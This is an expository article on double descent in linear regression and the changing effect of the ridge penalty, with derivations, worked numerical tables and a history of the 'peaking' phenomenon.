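# Double descent in linear regression and the changing effect of the ridge penalty

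## Linear regression, the ridge penalty and the double-descent curve

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of measurements. Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares, its standard fitting method, in 1805. As an analyst adds measurements to the model, its error on new cases can fall, climb to a sharp peak, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The peak occurs when the model has as many weights as examples to fit. Ridge regression, a variant from 1970 that penalises large weights, can remove the peak, and its effect on the fit differs between the two sides of the peak.

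### Training error, test risk and the U-shaped curve

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, introduce regression with an example about surfers. Suppose someone has records of 50 wipeouts on big waves and wants to predict how long the next surfer will stay under water. Each record contains the surfer's time under water, which is the label, and four features: wave height, wave period, water depth and wind speed. With a constant counted as a fifth feature, there are n = 50 training examples and p = 5 features.

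The features form a table X with n rows and p columns, and the labels form a list y. A candidate model is a list b of p coefficients, and its predictions are Xb. Least squares picks the b that minimises ‖y − Xb‖², the sum of squared gaps between labels and predictions. That sum divided by n is the training error.

We assume the labels follow y = x·β + ε, where β holds the true coefficients and ε is noise with variance σ². The test risk is the expected squared difference between the prediction and the noiseless target x·β on a new input. Adding σ² gives the expected squared error against noisy labels. The null risk, which is the test risk of always predicting zero, serves as a baseline. It is simplest for isotropic features, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If that variance is 1, the null risk equals the signal strength r², the sum of the squared true coefficients. The signal-to-noise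 ratio (SNR) is r²/σ².

Test risk splits into two parts. Imagine drawing many training sets and fitting a model to each. At a given input, write f for the true value, f̂ for the prediction from one training set, and f̄ for the average prediction over all of them. Then

E(f̂ − f)² = (f̄ − f)² + E(f̂ − f̄)²

because f̂ − f̄ averages to zero and the cross term vanishes. The first part is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over training sets. The second is the variance, which measures how far a single fit strays from that average. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, hold the training inputs fixed and average over the noise alone, and the same identity holds.

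A surfing model with wave height as its only feature would have high bias, because it would make much the same errors whichever 50 wipeouts it was trained on. Each further feature can remove some of that error, but it also adds a coefficient to estimate from the same 50 examples, which raises the variance. Plotted against the number of features p, the falling bias term and the rising variance term add up to the U-shaped curve shown in textbooks. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, call the bottom of the U the "sweet spot" and cite a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". The bias-variance decomposition is an identity, but the U shape also depends on the assumption that variance keeps rising as features are added.

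### Ridge as a penalty and as a prior

When p is below n and the linear model is correct, least squares has no bias, and by the Gauss–Markov theorem no other unbiased linear method has a smaller variance. Any linear method that improves on it has to accept some bias. Hoerl and Kennard proposed one way of doing so in 1970. Ridge regression minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

where ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and λ, the ridge penalty, sets the price of making them large. The solution has a closed form, (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, which exists for every λ above zero even when plain least squares has no unique answer. According to Bandeira and colleagues, the name refers to the long flat trough that appears in the least-squares error surface when features are strongly correlated.

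The same estimator comes out of Bayesian statistics. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and that, before seeing any data, the analyst holds each coefficient to be a draw from N(0, τ²), a Gaussian centred on zero with variance τ². This is the ridge prior. By Bayes' rule the negative logarithm of the probability of b given the data is, up to a constant, the first line below, and multiplying it by 2σ²/n gives the second:

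‖y − Xb‖²/(2σ²) + ‖b‖²/(2τ²)

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + (σ²/(nτ²))‖b‖²

Multiplying the objective by a positive number does not change which b minimizes it, so the most probable b is the ridge solution with λ = σ²/(nτ²). A narrower prior has a smaller τ² and therefore gives a heavier penalty.

Papers differ on whether to include the 1/n. Hastie and colleagues keep it. Bandeira and colleagues leave it out, as does Hastie (2020) in *Ridge Regularization*, so their λ is σ²/τ², which is n times as large. Throughout, λ means the weight in the version with the 1/n, and dividing the other kind by n converts it. Under this convention, λ falls as n grows, even if the prior stays the same. With σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.25, λ is 0.04 for 100 examples and 0.004 for 1,000.

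### More features than examples

Suppose two training examples have three features each. The first has feature values (1, 0, 1), the second has (0, 1, 1), and both have the label 3. An exact fit requires coefficients with b₁ + b₃ = 3 and b₂ + b₃ = 3. These two equations don't determine the three unknowns, because b₃ can be any number t as long as the other two coefficients are 3 − t. The solutions (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (−97, −97, 100) all have zero training error, but on a new input (1, 1, 0) they predict 6, 0 and −194.

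The minimum-norm solution is the one of these fits with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. That sum is 2(3 − t)² + t², which is lowest at t = 2, where the coefficients are (1, 1, 2) and the sum is 6, compared with 18 for (3, 3, 0) and 9 for (0, 0, 3). The ridge fit in this example is (1, 1, 2) multiplied by 3/(3 + 2λ), so it approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ goes to zero. This limit holds in general, which is why minimum-norm regression is also called "ridgeless" regression. When p is at or below n and no features are redundant, there is only one least-squares solution, so it is also the minimum-norm solution.

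Gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural-network training, reaches the same solution if it starts from zero. Each step adds to b a small multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xb), which is a sum of the training inputs weighted by the current errors. Starting from (0, 0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the coefficients move to (0.3, 0.3, 0.6), then to (0.51, 0.51, 1.02), and continue towards (1, 1, 2), with each step removing 30% of the remaining error. The coefficients are always a combination of the training inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and only one exact fit is such a combination. Hastie and colleagues give this argument as a short general proof, valid for any sufficiently small step size.

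A different starting point can lead to a different perfect fit. From (1, 1, −1), the initial predictions on both examples are also 0, so the steps are the same, but the path ends at (2, 2, 1), whose squared coefficients sum to 9. Starting at zero is enough to keep the coefficients small, without an explicit penalty.

### Wide, thin and empty directions

The effect of ridge on a fit depends on how the training inputs are spread. They form a cloud of points in a space with one axis per feature, and the cloud is usually longer in some directions than in others. The singular value decomposition of X finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, then the longest direction at right angles to that one, and so on until it has p perpendicular directions. Each direction has a sample variance s, which for features with mean zero is the average squared distance of the points from the origin along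 that direction. The two-example cloud above has s = 1.5 along (1, 1, 2), s = 0.5 along (1, −1, 0) and s = 0 along (1, 1, −1). The training inputs have no component in that last direction, so moving b along it turns one exact fit into another.

In these coordinates the regression separates into p problems with one coefficient each. Where s is positive, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by the shrinkage factor s/(s + λ). With λ = 0.5, the factors in the example are 0.75 and 0.5, and the coefficient along the empty direction is zero. Bandeira and colleagues identify the factor with the Wiener filter of signal processing. Under the ridge prior, s/λ is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance along the direction, so ridge shrinks the estimate more where the noise is larger relative to the signal.

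Bias and variance can also be calculated separately for each direction. If the true coefficient along a direction is θ, the squared bias of the ridge estimate is (λ/(s + λ))²θ² and its variance is (σ²/n)·s/(s + λ)². The table gives their sum for n = 100, σ² = 1 and θ = 0.5. With these values, the penalty of 0.04 minimizes the sum wherever s is positive. A prior with τ² = θ² = 0.25 implies the same penalty.

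| Direction | Sample variance s | Squared error as λ goes to 0 | Squared error at λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 |
| Thin | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Empty | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The penalty has little effect along the wide direction. Along the thin direction, the unpenalised estimate has four times the error of setting the coefficient to zero, which would give an error of θ² = 0.25. Ridge reduces the unpenalised error to a fifth of its value. Along the empty direction, the estimate is zero for every λ, so the error is θ², all of it bias. To get test risk, these coefficient errors must be weighted by how much new inputs vary along each direction, which may be a lot even where the training inputs vary little.

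### The curve in words

When n is fixed and p grows, the ratio γ = p/n gives the position on the curve for the minimum-norm least-squares fit. While p is below n, the model is underparameterised, and the test risk can follow the textbook U shape. As p approaches n, the cloud of training points becomes thin in some directions. For Gaussian features, Bandeira and colleagues give the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, which is the ratio of the cloud's longest extent to its shortest, as roughly (√n + √p)/(√n − √p). This ratio is 3 when p is a quarter of n and 19 when p is 81% of n, and it grows without limit as p approaches n. Noise along the thinnest directions then produces very large coefficients, and the test risk rises sharply.

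At p = n, the interpolation threshold, the model is first able to fit every training example exactly. Beyond it the model is overparameterised and training error stays at zero, but the fit keeps changing as p grows. Hastie and colleagues explain that adding columns to X lets the model match the same labels by spreading the coefficients over more features, which lowers the smallest possible norm. This reduces the variance and therefore the test risk. However, n examples can cover at most n of the p directions, so the share of directions without data grows, which pushes the risk back up. The second descent therefore need not reach as low as the first.

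Hastie demonstrated the effect on 100 examples of a nonlinear function of nine variables, with an SNR of 3. The model was a sum of flexible curves with between 10 and 271 coefficients in total. The test error of the minimum-norm fit began rising almost immediately as coefficients were added, peaked at about 2,000 near 100 coefficients, and then fell. Ridge with the best λ at each size gave a fairly flat curve with its minimum near 20 coefficients. In this case, the extra features gave no improvement over a small model with a ridge penalty.

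Double descent is consistent with the bias-variance decomposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes it largely to the variance term, which can grow sharply near the threshold and decrease again past it. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) makes the related argument that the second descent appears only when error is measured at new inputs. At the training inputs, with fresh noise in the labels, every exact fit has zero bias and a variance of σ², so a model with p = n and one with p = 100n have the same expected error.

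### From "peaking" to "double descent"

The peak was known before it was called double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data. Their plots kept the number of features fixed and showed the number of examples on the horizontal axis. The peak appears whichever number is varied, because it depends on their ratio, but varying the number of examples gives the stranger-sounding result that more data can make the predictions worse. The 1989 paper also showed that some form of regularisation, the general term for methods such as the ridge penalty, was beneficial. In 1990, Opper and colleagues gave a first theory, proving for particular settings that the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as one moves away from the point n = p.

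Through the 1990s, double descent was studied mainly by statistical physicists and by researchers in pattern recognition, who called it "peaking", as Viering and Loog recount in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021). In 1998, Skurichina and Duin found that adding features made of random numbers could improve a classifier at the peak. In 2000, Duin published what Loog and colleagues regard as the first curves on real data with the number of features on the horizontal axis. Accounts differ on the earliest work. Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), credits Opper in 1989, while Lin and Dobriban's list of early works in *What causes the test error?* (2020) begins with Hertz and colleagues in the same year.

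Belkin and colleagues coined "double descent" in a paper posted in 2018 and published in 2019, and their experiments extended the pattern to neural networks and random forests. They explained what they called its "historical absence" by noting that classical statistics mostly used a small, fixed set of features and nearly always regularised richer models, which hides the peak. Loog and colleagues replied that researchers had not overlooked the pattern, but granted that the new results went significantly beyond linear models. The point about regularisation still holds, because a statistician who always tunes a ridge penalty may never see the peak.

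In *Prior knowledge and overfitting*, Grosse (2013) simulated a regression with 100 features and found that test error peaked at about 100 examples. Adding a ridge penalty removed the peak at each of several strengths. Grosse then tried a deliberately wrong penalty, which pulled the coefficients towards the exact opposite of their true values. With few examples, this did worse than no penalty. With about 100 examples it still removed the peak, and with more it continued to beat the unpenalised fit. Grosse concluded that the penalty in linear regression corrects a known fault in the algorithm rather than encoding knowledge about where good solutions lie.

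That reading fits the region around the threshold, where the damage comes from thin directions and almost any pull away from huge coefficients helps. It fits less well where examples are few, because most directions are then empty and the centre of the prior alone determines the coefficients along them. A false centre did harm in Grosse's own experiment. Below the threshold, as the ridge prior widens, the fit approaches ordinary least squares and the prior drops out. Above it, the coefficients along the empty directions stay at zero however wide the prior becomes, so a fit with "no penalty" still depends on the prior to select among the exact fits. The ridge penalty thus both damps noise along thin directions and fills in coefficients along empty ones. The open question is how the balance between these two effects changes as p passes n, and how that change affects the test risk.

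## Exact results for the fit without a penalty

When the penalty is zero and the features are isotropic, the costs of thin and empty directions both have simple formulas. Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together, with p/n approaching γ, and prove that the test risk of the minimum-norm fit approaches

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1

The proof assumes independent features with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above four, so the features need not be Gaussian. When n is large, the test risk is close to the formula for almost every training set, not only on average. The formula for γ below 1 is an older result from random matrix theory and also holds for correlated features.

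### Splitting the error in two

With isotropic features of variance 1, the test risk is the squared distance between the fitted coefficients β̂ and the true ones, averaged over the noise. Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica, in a 2023 lecture note, split this distance using only linear algebra. Let Π be the projection onto the empty directions, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in those directions and removes the rest. Let X⁺ be the matrix that turns a list of labels into the minimum-norm coefficients. Since the labels are Xβ + ε, the error is

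β̂ − β = X⁺ε − Πβ

The noise term X⁺ε lies in the directions that the data span, while Πβ lies in the empty ones. The two are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem

‖β̂ − β‖² = ‖Πβ‖² + ‖X⁺ε‖²

This holds for any single training set, whatever produced the noise. After averaging over the noise, the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

The earlier case of two examples with three features illustrates the first term. Suppose the true coefficients are (3, 3, 0) and there is no noise. Both labels are then 3, and the minimum-norm fit is (1, 1, 2). The error is (−2, −2, 2), which points along the empty direction. Its squared length is 12, compared with 18 for the true coefficients, so the fit misses two thirds of the signal even without noise.

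The fit in that case misses more of the signal than average. For Gaussian features, the directions spanned by the data have no preferred orientation, so they capture the same expected share of any β. If p coefficient vectors of length r are at right angles to one another, their squared lengths sum to pr², and a projection onto n dimensions keeps exactly nr² of that sum. The expected share is therefore n/p, or 1/γ, and the bias term is the remaining r²(1 − 1/γ). On average, the fit misses one third of the signal with three features and two examples, and three quarters with 400 features and 100 examples. When p is at or below n, there are no empty directions, so the bias is zero.

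### Why the variance rises and then falls

Without a penalty, a direction with sample variance s contributes σ²/(ns) to the variance. If s were 1 in every direction, the p contributions would add up to σ²p/n, which is σ²γ. In a random sample, s varies between directions, and the small values raise the total more than the large values lower it. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a theorem about large random matrices, describes how s is distributed. For γ below 1, the values of s fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², and the average of 1/s is 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying σ²γ by this average gives the variance in the formula, σ²γ/(1 − γ).

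At γ = 0.5, the sample variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9, and the variance of the fit is twice what it would be if the sample variance were the same in every direction. At γ = 0.9, the smallest sample variance is about 0.003, and the variance of the fit is 10 times what it would be with equal sample variances.

Above the threshold, n directions contain data. The features have a total variance of about p, so each of these directions has variance γ on average. The lower end of the interval is (√γ − 1)², which is 0.17 at γ = 2, 1 at γ = 4 and 4.7 at γ = 10, so directions with little variance gradually disappear as γ grows. The average of 1/s is 1/(γ − 1). Each direction contributes σ²/n times this average, so the n contributions add up to σ²/(γ − 1).

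The variance is the same at γ and 1/γ because it depends only on the non-zero singular values of X, which don't change when X is transposed. A fit with 200 features and 100 examples therefore has the same expected variance as one with 100 features and 200 examples, although their biases differ.

### A worked curve

The table applies the formulas to a signal strength of r² = 4 and a noise variance of σ² = 1, so the SNR and the null risk are both 4. The last column gives the squared norm of the fitted coefficients.

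| γ = p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Test risk | Squared norm of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 | 13.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 | 0.51 |

The norm column comes from a companion result by Hastie and colleagues. The squared norm approaches r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) above it. Noise adds the same amount to the squared norm as to the test risk, because X⁺ε is part of both the fitted coefficients and their error. The second descent is therefore the fall in this noise term as the coefficients spread over more columns.

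However, a smaller norm does not always mean a better fit. The other component of the squared norm, r²/γ, is the signal that the fit has captured, and it also shrinks as γ grows. Between γ = 2 and γ = 10, the squared norm falls from 3 to 0.51 while the test risk rises from 3 to 3.71. As γ goes to infinity, the coefficients go to zero and the test risk returns to the null risk.

The low point past the threshold is where the bias rises as fast as the variance falls. The bias grows at the rate r²/γ² and the variance shrinks at the rate σ²/(γ − 1)². When the SNR is above 1, these are equal at

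γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1)

which is 2 in the table. The test risk there is σ²(2√SNR − 1), or 3. A stronger signal moves the low point towards the threshold and deepens it relative to the null risk. With an SNR of 25 it lies at γ = 1.25, where the risk is 9 against a null risk of 25. When the SNR is 1 or less there is no low point. The risk falls steadily towards the null risk without ever going below it, so every overparameterised fit does worse than always predicting zero.

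Even in the favourable case, the fit does no better than the null risk in a range of γ around the threshold. Its risk is lower than the null risk only when γ is less than SNR/(SNR + 1) or greater than SNR/(SNR − 1). For an SNR of 4, these limits are 0.8 and 1.33.

The risk is lowest at the far left of the curve, where γ is close to zero, because the set-up fixes the signal strength at 4 for every p and the model always contains every feature that matters. A small p therefore means that the analyst already knows which few features to use. Each row of the table describes a different problem with the same total signal, not a stage of one analysis in which someone keeps adding features.

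### The peak at finite sample sizes

The limiting formulas are infinite only at γ = 1. For real sample sizes, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features*, give the exact average over training sets when the features are Gaussian. If the model contains every relevant feature, the test risk is

σ²·p/(n − p − 1) for p up to n − 2

r²(1 − n/p) + σ²·n/(p − n − 1) for p from n + 2 upwards

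and it is infinite at p = n − 1, n and n + 1. Leo Breiman and David Freedman had already worked out the underparameterised case.

The denominators have a geometric explanation. Each feature's column in X is a vector with n entries. The variance of that feature's coefficient is σ² divided by the squared length of the part of the column orthogonal to the other p − 1 columns. This part lies in a space of n − p + 1 dimensions, so its squared length is a sum of n − p + 1 squared Gaussians. The average reciprocal of a sum of k squared Gaussians is 1/(k − 2), so the average variance is σ²/(n − p − 1) for each coefficient and p times that in total. When k is 1 or 2, the sum is close to zero often enough to make the average reciprocal infinite. Above the threshold, the same argument applies to the rows of X, with n and p exchanged.

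For Gaussian features, XᵀX follows the Wishart distribution. The lecture slides *Double descent in linear models* (Kasy, 2026) derive both formulas from the known average of its inverse and plot them for r² = 4, σ² = 1 and n = 100, the case in the table. The exact risk is 10 at p = 90, compared with 9 in the limit, and 11.5 at p = 110, compared with 10.4. It is close to 100 at p = 98 and p = 102. At p = 200 it is 3.01, so the limit is accurate away from the threshold even with 100 examples.

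The exact formula also shows that collecting more data can increase the test risk when p stays fixed. With 100 features, the average test risk rises from 3.0 for 50 examples to 10.4 for 90, then falls to 1.0 for 200. Mattsson and colleagues explain the rise without probability. The noise error X⁺ε is the shortest vector v that satisfies Xv = ε. While n is below p, each new example adds an equation that rules out some solutions, so the shortest remaining solution is at least as long as before.

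The average risk can be infinite even when every fit has finite risk, because very bad training sets are common enough to dominate the average. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, measure how common they are. For a broad class of continuous features, the probability that the risk exceeds its bias by more than x falls roughly as x raised to the power −(|p − n| + 1)/2. At p = n the power is −1/2, so an excess 100 times as large is still about a tenth as likely. The average is finite only when the power is below −1, which requires p and n to differ by at least 2, as in the exact Gaussian result. At p = n, the average over simulated training sets will not settle on a value as more are added, because the worst draw so far keeps dominating the total.

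Zhu and Lu also prove that the slow decay occurs for any linear method that fits the training labels exactly, not just the minimum-norm solution. Any such method has to fit the noise in the directions that the data span, which is enough to produce a heavy tail. The practical danger is greatest near the threshold. With n = 100 and p = 200, the exponent is −50.5 and extreme risks are vanishingly rare. For large n and p on the overparameterised side, *On Eigenvector Statistics of Large-Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices with Applications* (2026) gives a central limit theorem that describes the typical fluctuations of the variance term, which are centred on σ²/(γ − 1) for isotropic features.

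The peak also depends on the training inputs being random. Mattsson and colleagues repeated their simulation with perpendicular training inputs, up to n = p. The noise error still rose as n approached p, but far less than with independent Gaussian inputs. If the inputs are perpendicular and each has squared length p, the variance is σ²n/p, which reaches only σ² at the threshold. The peak occurs because some training inputs are close to linear combinations of others, as random inputs almost always are when n is close to p, and not simply because there are as many features as examples.

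### When added features carry missing signal

An analyst who adds features usually hopes to capture something that the model has so far left out. Hastie and colleagues treat this case by supposing that the label depends on many independent, equal-variance features, of which the model sees only p. Let m be the share of the signal strength that belongs to the features left out. The model cannot predict their contribution from the features it has, so during fitting that contribution acts as extra noise with variance mr². The test risk becomes

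mr² + (mr² + σ²)·γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1

mr² + (1 − m)r²(1 − 1/γ) + (mr² + σ²)/(γ − 1) for γ above 1

The omitted signal adds to the error in two ways. Its absence from every prediction gives the first term, and its disturbance of the estimates of the included coefficients gives its part of the last term. A new feature that lowers m reduces both. Above the threshold, adding features can therefore lower both the variance and the missing signal, and for a while this can outweigh the effect of the growing share of empty directions.

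Whether it does so depends on how fast the missing signal shrinks as γ grows. Hastie and colleagues use the example m = (1 + γ)⁻ᵃ, in which the early features carry more of the signal when a is larger. The following table gives the lowest risk on each side of the threshold for r² = 4 and σ² = 1, calculated from their formula.

| a | Signal captured at p = n | Lowest risk below the threshold | Lowest risk above the threshold |
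|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.0, at γ = 0 | 3.7, at γ = 5.8 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.7, at γ = 0.2 | 3.4, at γ = 3.0 |
| 3 | 88% | 3.0, at γ = 0.3 | 3.2, at γ = 2.4 |
| 5 | 97% | 1.9, at γ = 0.4 | 3.0, at γ = 2.1 |

For a = 1 and a = 2, the best model is overparameterised. For a = 3 and a = 5, it is a small model at the bottom of the curve's initial U shape. These two curves fall at first, unlike the curve for the complete model, which rises from the start.

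Hastie and colleagues show that the risk is lowest past the threshold if the SNR is above 1 and a is at most 1 + 1/SNR. Starting from an empty model, a small increase in γ recovers ar² of signal and adds r² + σ² of variance per unit of γ. If a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, the recovered signal never exceeds the added variance, so no model below the threshold beats predicting zero. Above the threshold, an SNR greater than 1 ensures that the risk eventually drops below the risk of predicting zero, so the minimum must be there.

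For an SNR of 4, the condition requires a to be at most 1.25. The condition is sufficient, but the row for a = 2 shows that it is not necessary. In this example, the regime with the lower risk changes between a = 2 and a = 3. When the SNR is 1 or less, the overparameterised fit never beats the null risk, whatever the value of a.

The best overparameterised model improves on predicting zero by only about 6% for a = 1 and about 16% for a = 2. At a = 2 and γ = 3, the risk is 3.375, of which 0.25 comes directly from the omitted features, 0.625 from variance, and 2.5 from bias due to empty directions. At this SNR, the large model has lower risk than the small ones mainly because their risk is high, and it still misses most of the signal. Far beyond the low point, the risk rises back towards 4.

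### Weak features and well-chosen ones

The model of Belkin and colleagues has D relevant Gaussian features, and the analyst picks p of them at random. The chosen features capture a share p/D of the signal on average, so the model doesn't need to assume a particular rate of decay. In their example there are 100 features and 40 examples, with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Adding the first feature recovers 0.01 of the signal but adds about 0.027 of variance, because the signal in the other 99 features acts as noise. The risk therefore rises from the first feature, and the best model below the threshold has no features and a risk of 1. Past the threshold the risk falls until p = 100, where it is 0.63.

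Using every available feature is best in this model when the SNR exceeds D/(D − n − 1). That bound is 1.7 in the example, well below the SNR of 25. The bound approaches 1 when the relevant features far outnumber the examples.

Belkin and colleagues then let the squared coefficients fall off as 1/j² and have the analyst add the features in order of importance, which they call "prescient" selection. By their formula, the test risk is now lowest below the threshold, at 14 features, where it is about 0.08, an eighth of the full model's risk. The total signal, the noise and the number of examples are the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether the analyst knows which features to try first, which is also what a stands for in the earlier table. The case for going past the threshold is thus strongest when there are many useful features that are individually weak and hard to rank.

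Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, reach a similar conclusion for a different kind of table. They start from the D × D matrix of the discrete Fourier transform, whose entries are samples of waves, and keep a random set of rows as examples and a random set of columns as features. Belkin and colleagues had solved the noiseless case above the threshold, and Xu, Shen and Zhao add noise and the underparameterised case. The risk is again infinite at p = n. With the signal strength set to 1, the lowest risk above the threshold is 1 − (1 − σ²)n/D, reached when the model uses all D features.

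Xu and colleagues report that whether the underparameterised or overparameterised fit is better depends on the noise level and on n/D, with low noise favouring the overparameterised fit. Comparing their two minimum-risk formulas shows more specifically that the best overparameterised model has the lower risk whenever σ² is below 1 (here, an SNR above 1), for every value of n/D. With the numbers from the Gaussian example, the full Fourier model has a limiting risk of 0.616, slightly less than the Gaussian model's 0.63. The rows of the full Fourier matrix are orthogonal, so the fit has no small nonzero singular values to amplify the noise.

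### Designs with more than one peak

All of these results place the peak at p = n and assume that every example can vary along every feature. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, drop that assumption. For example, suppose that 60 of 100 examples are non-zero only on one half of the features, and the other 40 only on the other half. The regression then splits into two separate regressions. The first has its threshold when its half contains 60 features, at p = 120, and the second when its half contains 40, at p = 80.

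Huang and colleagues extend this to overlapping patterns. They record which examples have zero variance along which directions, and derive from this where the variance can diverge. Correlation between examples can also produce extra peaks. In one of their experiments, enlarging a training set of 100 examples with randomly permuted copies, a simple form of data augmentation, turned the single peak into several. If every example has some variance in every direction and the examples share the same principal directions, the only peak is at γ = 1, however unequal their variances are.

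## Why a fixed ridge penalty constrains the fit less as features are added

If the ridge penalty λ is held fixed while features are added, the penalty term in the objective stays the same, but its effect on the fit changes. A case with a single training example shows why.

### One example with many equal features

The example has the label 1 and p features that all equal 1, so the prediction is the sum of the coefficients. Ridge minimises

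(1 − (b₁ + … + bₚ))² + λ(b₁² + … + bₚ²)

For any given sum, the squares are smallest in total when all the coefficients are equal. Writing b for their common value and setting the derivative to zero gives b = 1/(p + λ), so the prediction is

p/(p + λ)

With λ = 1, the prediction is 0.5 for one feature, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for 99.

An exact fit needs coefficients that add up to 1. With one feature, the coefficient must be 1, so the penalty is 1. With nine features, each coefficient can be 1/9, and their squares add up to a penalty of only 1/9. With 99 features, the penalty is 1/99. Predicting zero gives a squared error of 1 regardless of the number of features. As features are added, the penalty for an exact fit shrinks while the error from predicting zero stays the same, so the minimum of the squared error plus the penalty moves towards the exact fit.

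The p equal features act like one feature with a penalty of λ/p. The same holds for larger datasets. If an analyst includes k copies of every feature, the penalty on a total coefficient of c is smallest when each copy gets c/k, which makes it λc²/k. Using ten copies of every feature therefore changes the predictions exactly as dividing λ by 10 would, although the copies contain no new information.

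### Shrinkage with random features

Features in real data are rarely copies, and all the examples have to share one set of coefficients. Isotropic features of variance 1 are a better model. When p is much larger than n, each training input has a squared length of about p, and any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, because the cosine of the angle between them is only about 1/√p in size. Coefficients that fit one example then have little effect on the prediction for another. Ridge solves something close to n separate one-example problems, and each fitted value is roughly the label multiplied by

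p/(p + nλ) = γ/(γ + λ)

Ridge regression multiplies the coefficient along each principal direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the sample variance in that direction. When γ is above 1, the nonzero values of s lie between (√γ − 1)² and (√γ + 1)². The lower end of this interval rises as γ grows, so a fixed λ shrinks the coefficients less. At γ = 100, the interval runs from 81 to 121, and a penalty of 0.1 leaves every factor above 0.998. At γ = 1, the interval extends down to zero, and any positive penalty removes almost all of a coefficient whose s is close enough to zero.

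The table shows the factors for λ = 0.1. The averages cover only the directions that contain data.

| γ = p/n | Range of sample variances | Smallest factor | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.17 to 5.8 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 4.7 to 17.3 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The average factor falls until the number of features p reaches the number of examples n, then rises. A fixed penalty therefore shrinks the least-squares fit more as features are added up to p = n, and less as more are added after that. With a single example and equal features, the factor only rises, because p already equals n at the first feature.

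When the penalty λ is much smaller than the smallest sample variance, s/(s + λ) is close to 1 − λ/s. The average reduction is then about λ times the average of 1/s. That average also determines how much an unpenalised fit amplifies noise, so ridge has its largest effect at the ratios where the unpenalised fit is noisiest.

Two changes reduce the penalty's effect past the threshold. The directions with very small sample variance disappear, and the remaining directions have larger sample variances because the total variance p is spread over only n of them. Comparing γ = 4 with γ = 1/4 isolates the second change. A table with 400 features and 100 examples has the same distribution of singular values as one with 100 features and 400 examples, so the relative spread of the sample variances is the same. But a sample variance is a squared singular value divided by n, and n is four times smaller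 in the first table, so its sample variances are four times as large. A penalty of 0.1 there gives the same shrinkage factors as a penalty of 0.025 in the second table.

### The effective ridge κ

Shrinkage factors describe the directions of one particular training set. New inputs vary according to the true feature covariance Σ, so it helps to express the shrinkage in terms of Σ instead. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, reviews results from random matrix theory that do this. For large n and p, the fitted model shrinks the signal on average as much as ridge would if the analyst knew Σ exactly and used a larger penalty κ, the effective ridge. It solves

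κ = λ + κ·(1/n)tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹]

The trace adds up v/(v + κ) over the true variances v, in the same way that shrinkage factors add up over sample variances.

κ exceeds λ because each example influences its own fitted value. Setting the derivative of the ridge objective to zero gives

λb = average of xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ·b) over the n examples

so the coefficients are a sum of training inputs weighted by their residuals. Now suppose the analyst leaves out example i and refits, obtaining coefficients b₋ᵢ. The error on example i is then larger than its training residual by some factor 1 + q, and in a large sample q is nearly the same for every example. Multiplying both sides by this factor gives

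λ(1 + q)b ≈ average of xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ·b₋ᵢ)

Since b₋ᵢ does not depend on xᵢ, the right-hand side is close on average to Σ(β − b). This gives the equation for ridge regression with a known covariance and penalty κ = λ(1 + q). *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) writes κ in this form, with δ in place of q. For isotropic features and λ = 0.1, the factor 1 + q is 1.3 at γ = 1/4, 3.7 at γ = 1 and 31 at γ = 4. Past the threshold, training residuals are a small fraction of the errors on new examples.

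When Σ = I, the trace is p/(1 + κ). The definition becomes κ = λ + κγ/(1 + κ), a quadratic equation whose non-negative solution is

κ = ½(λ + γ − 1 + √((λ + γ − 1)² + 4λ))

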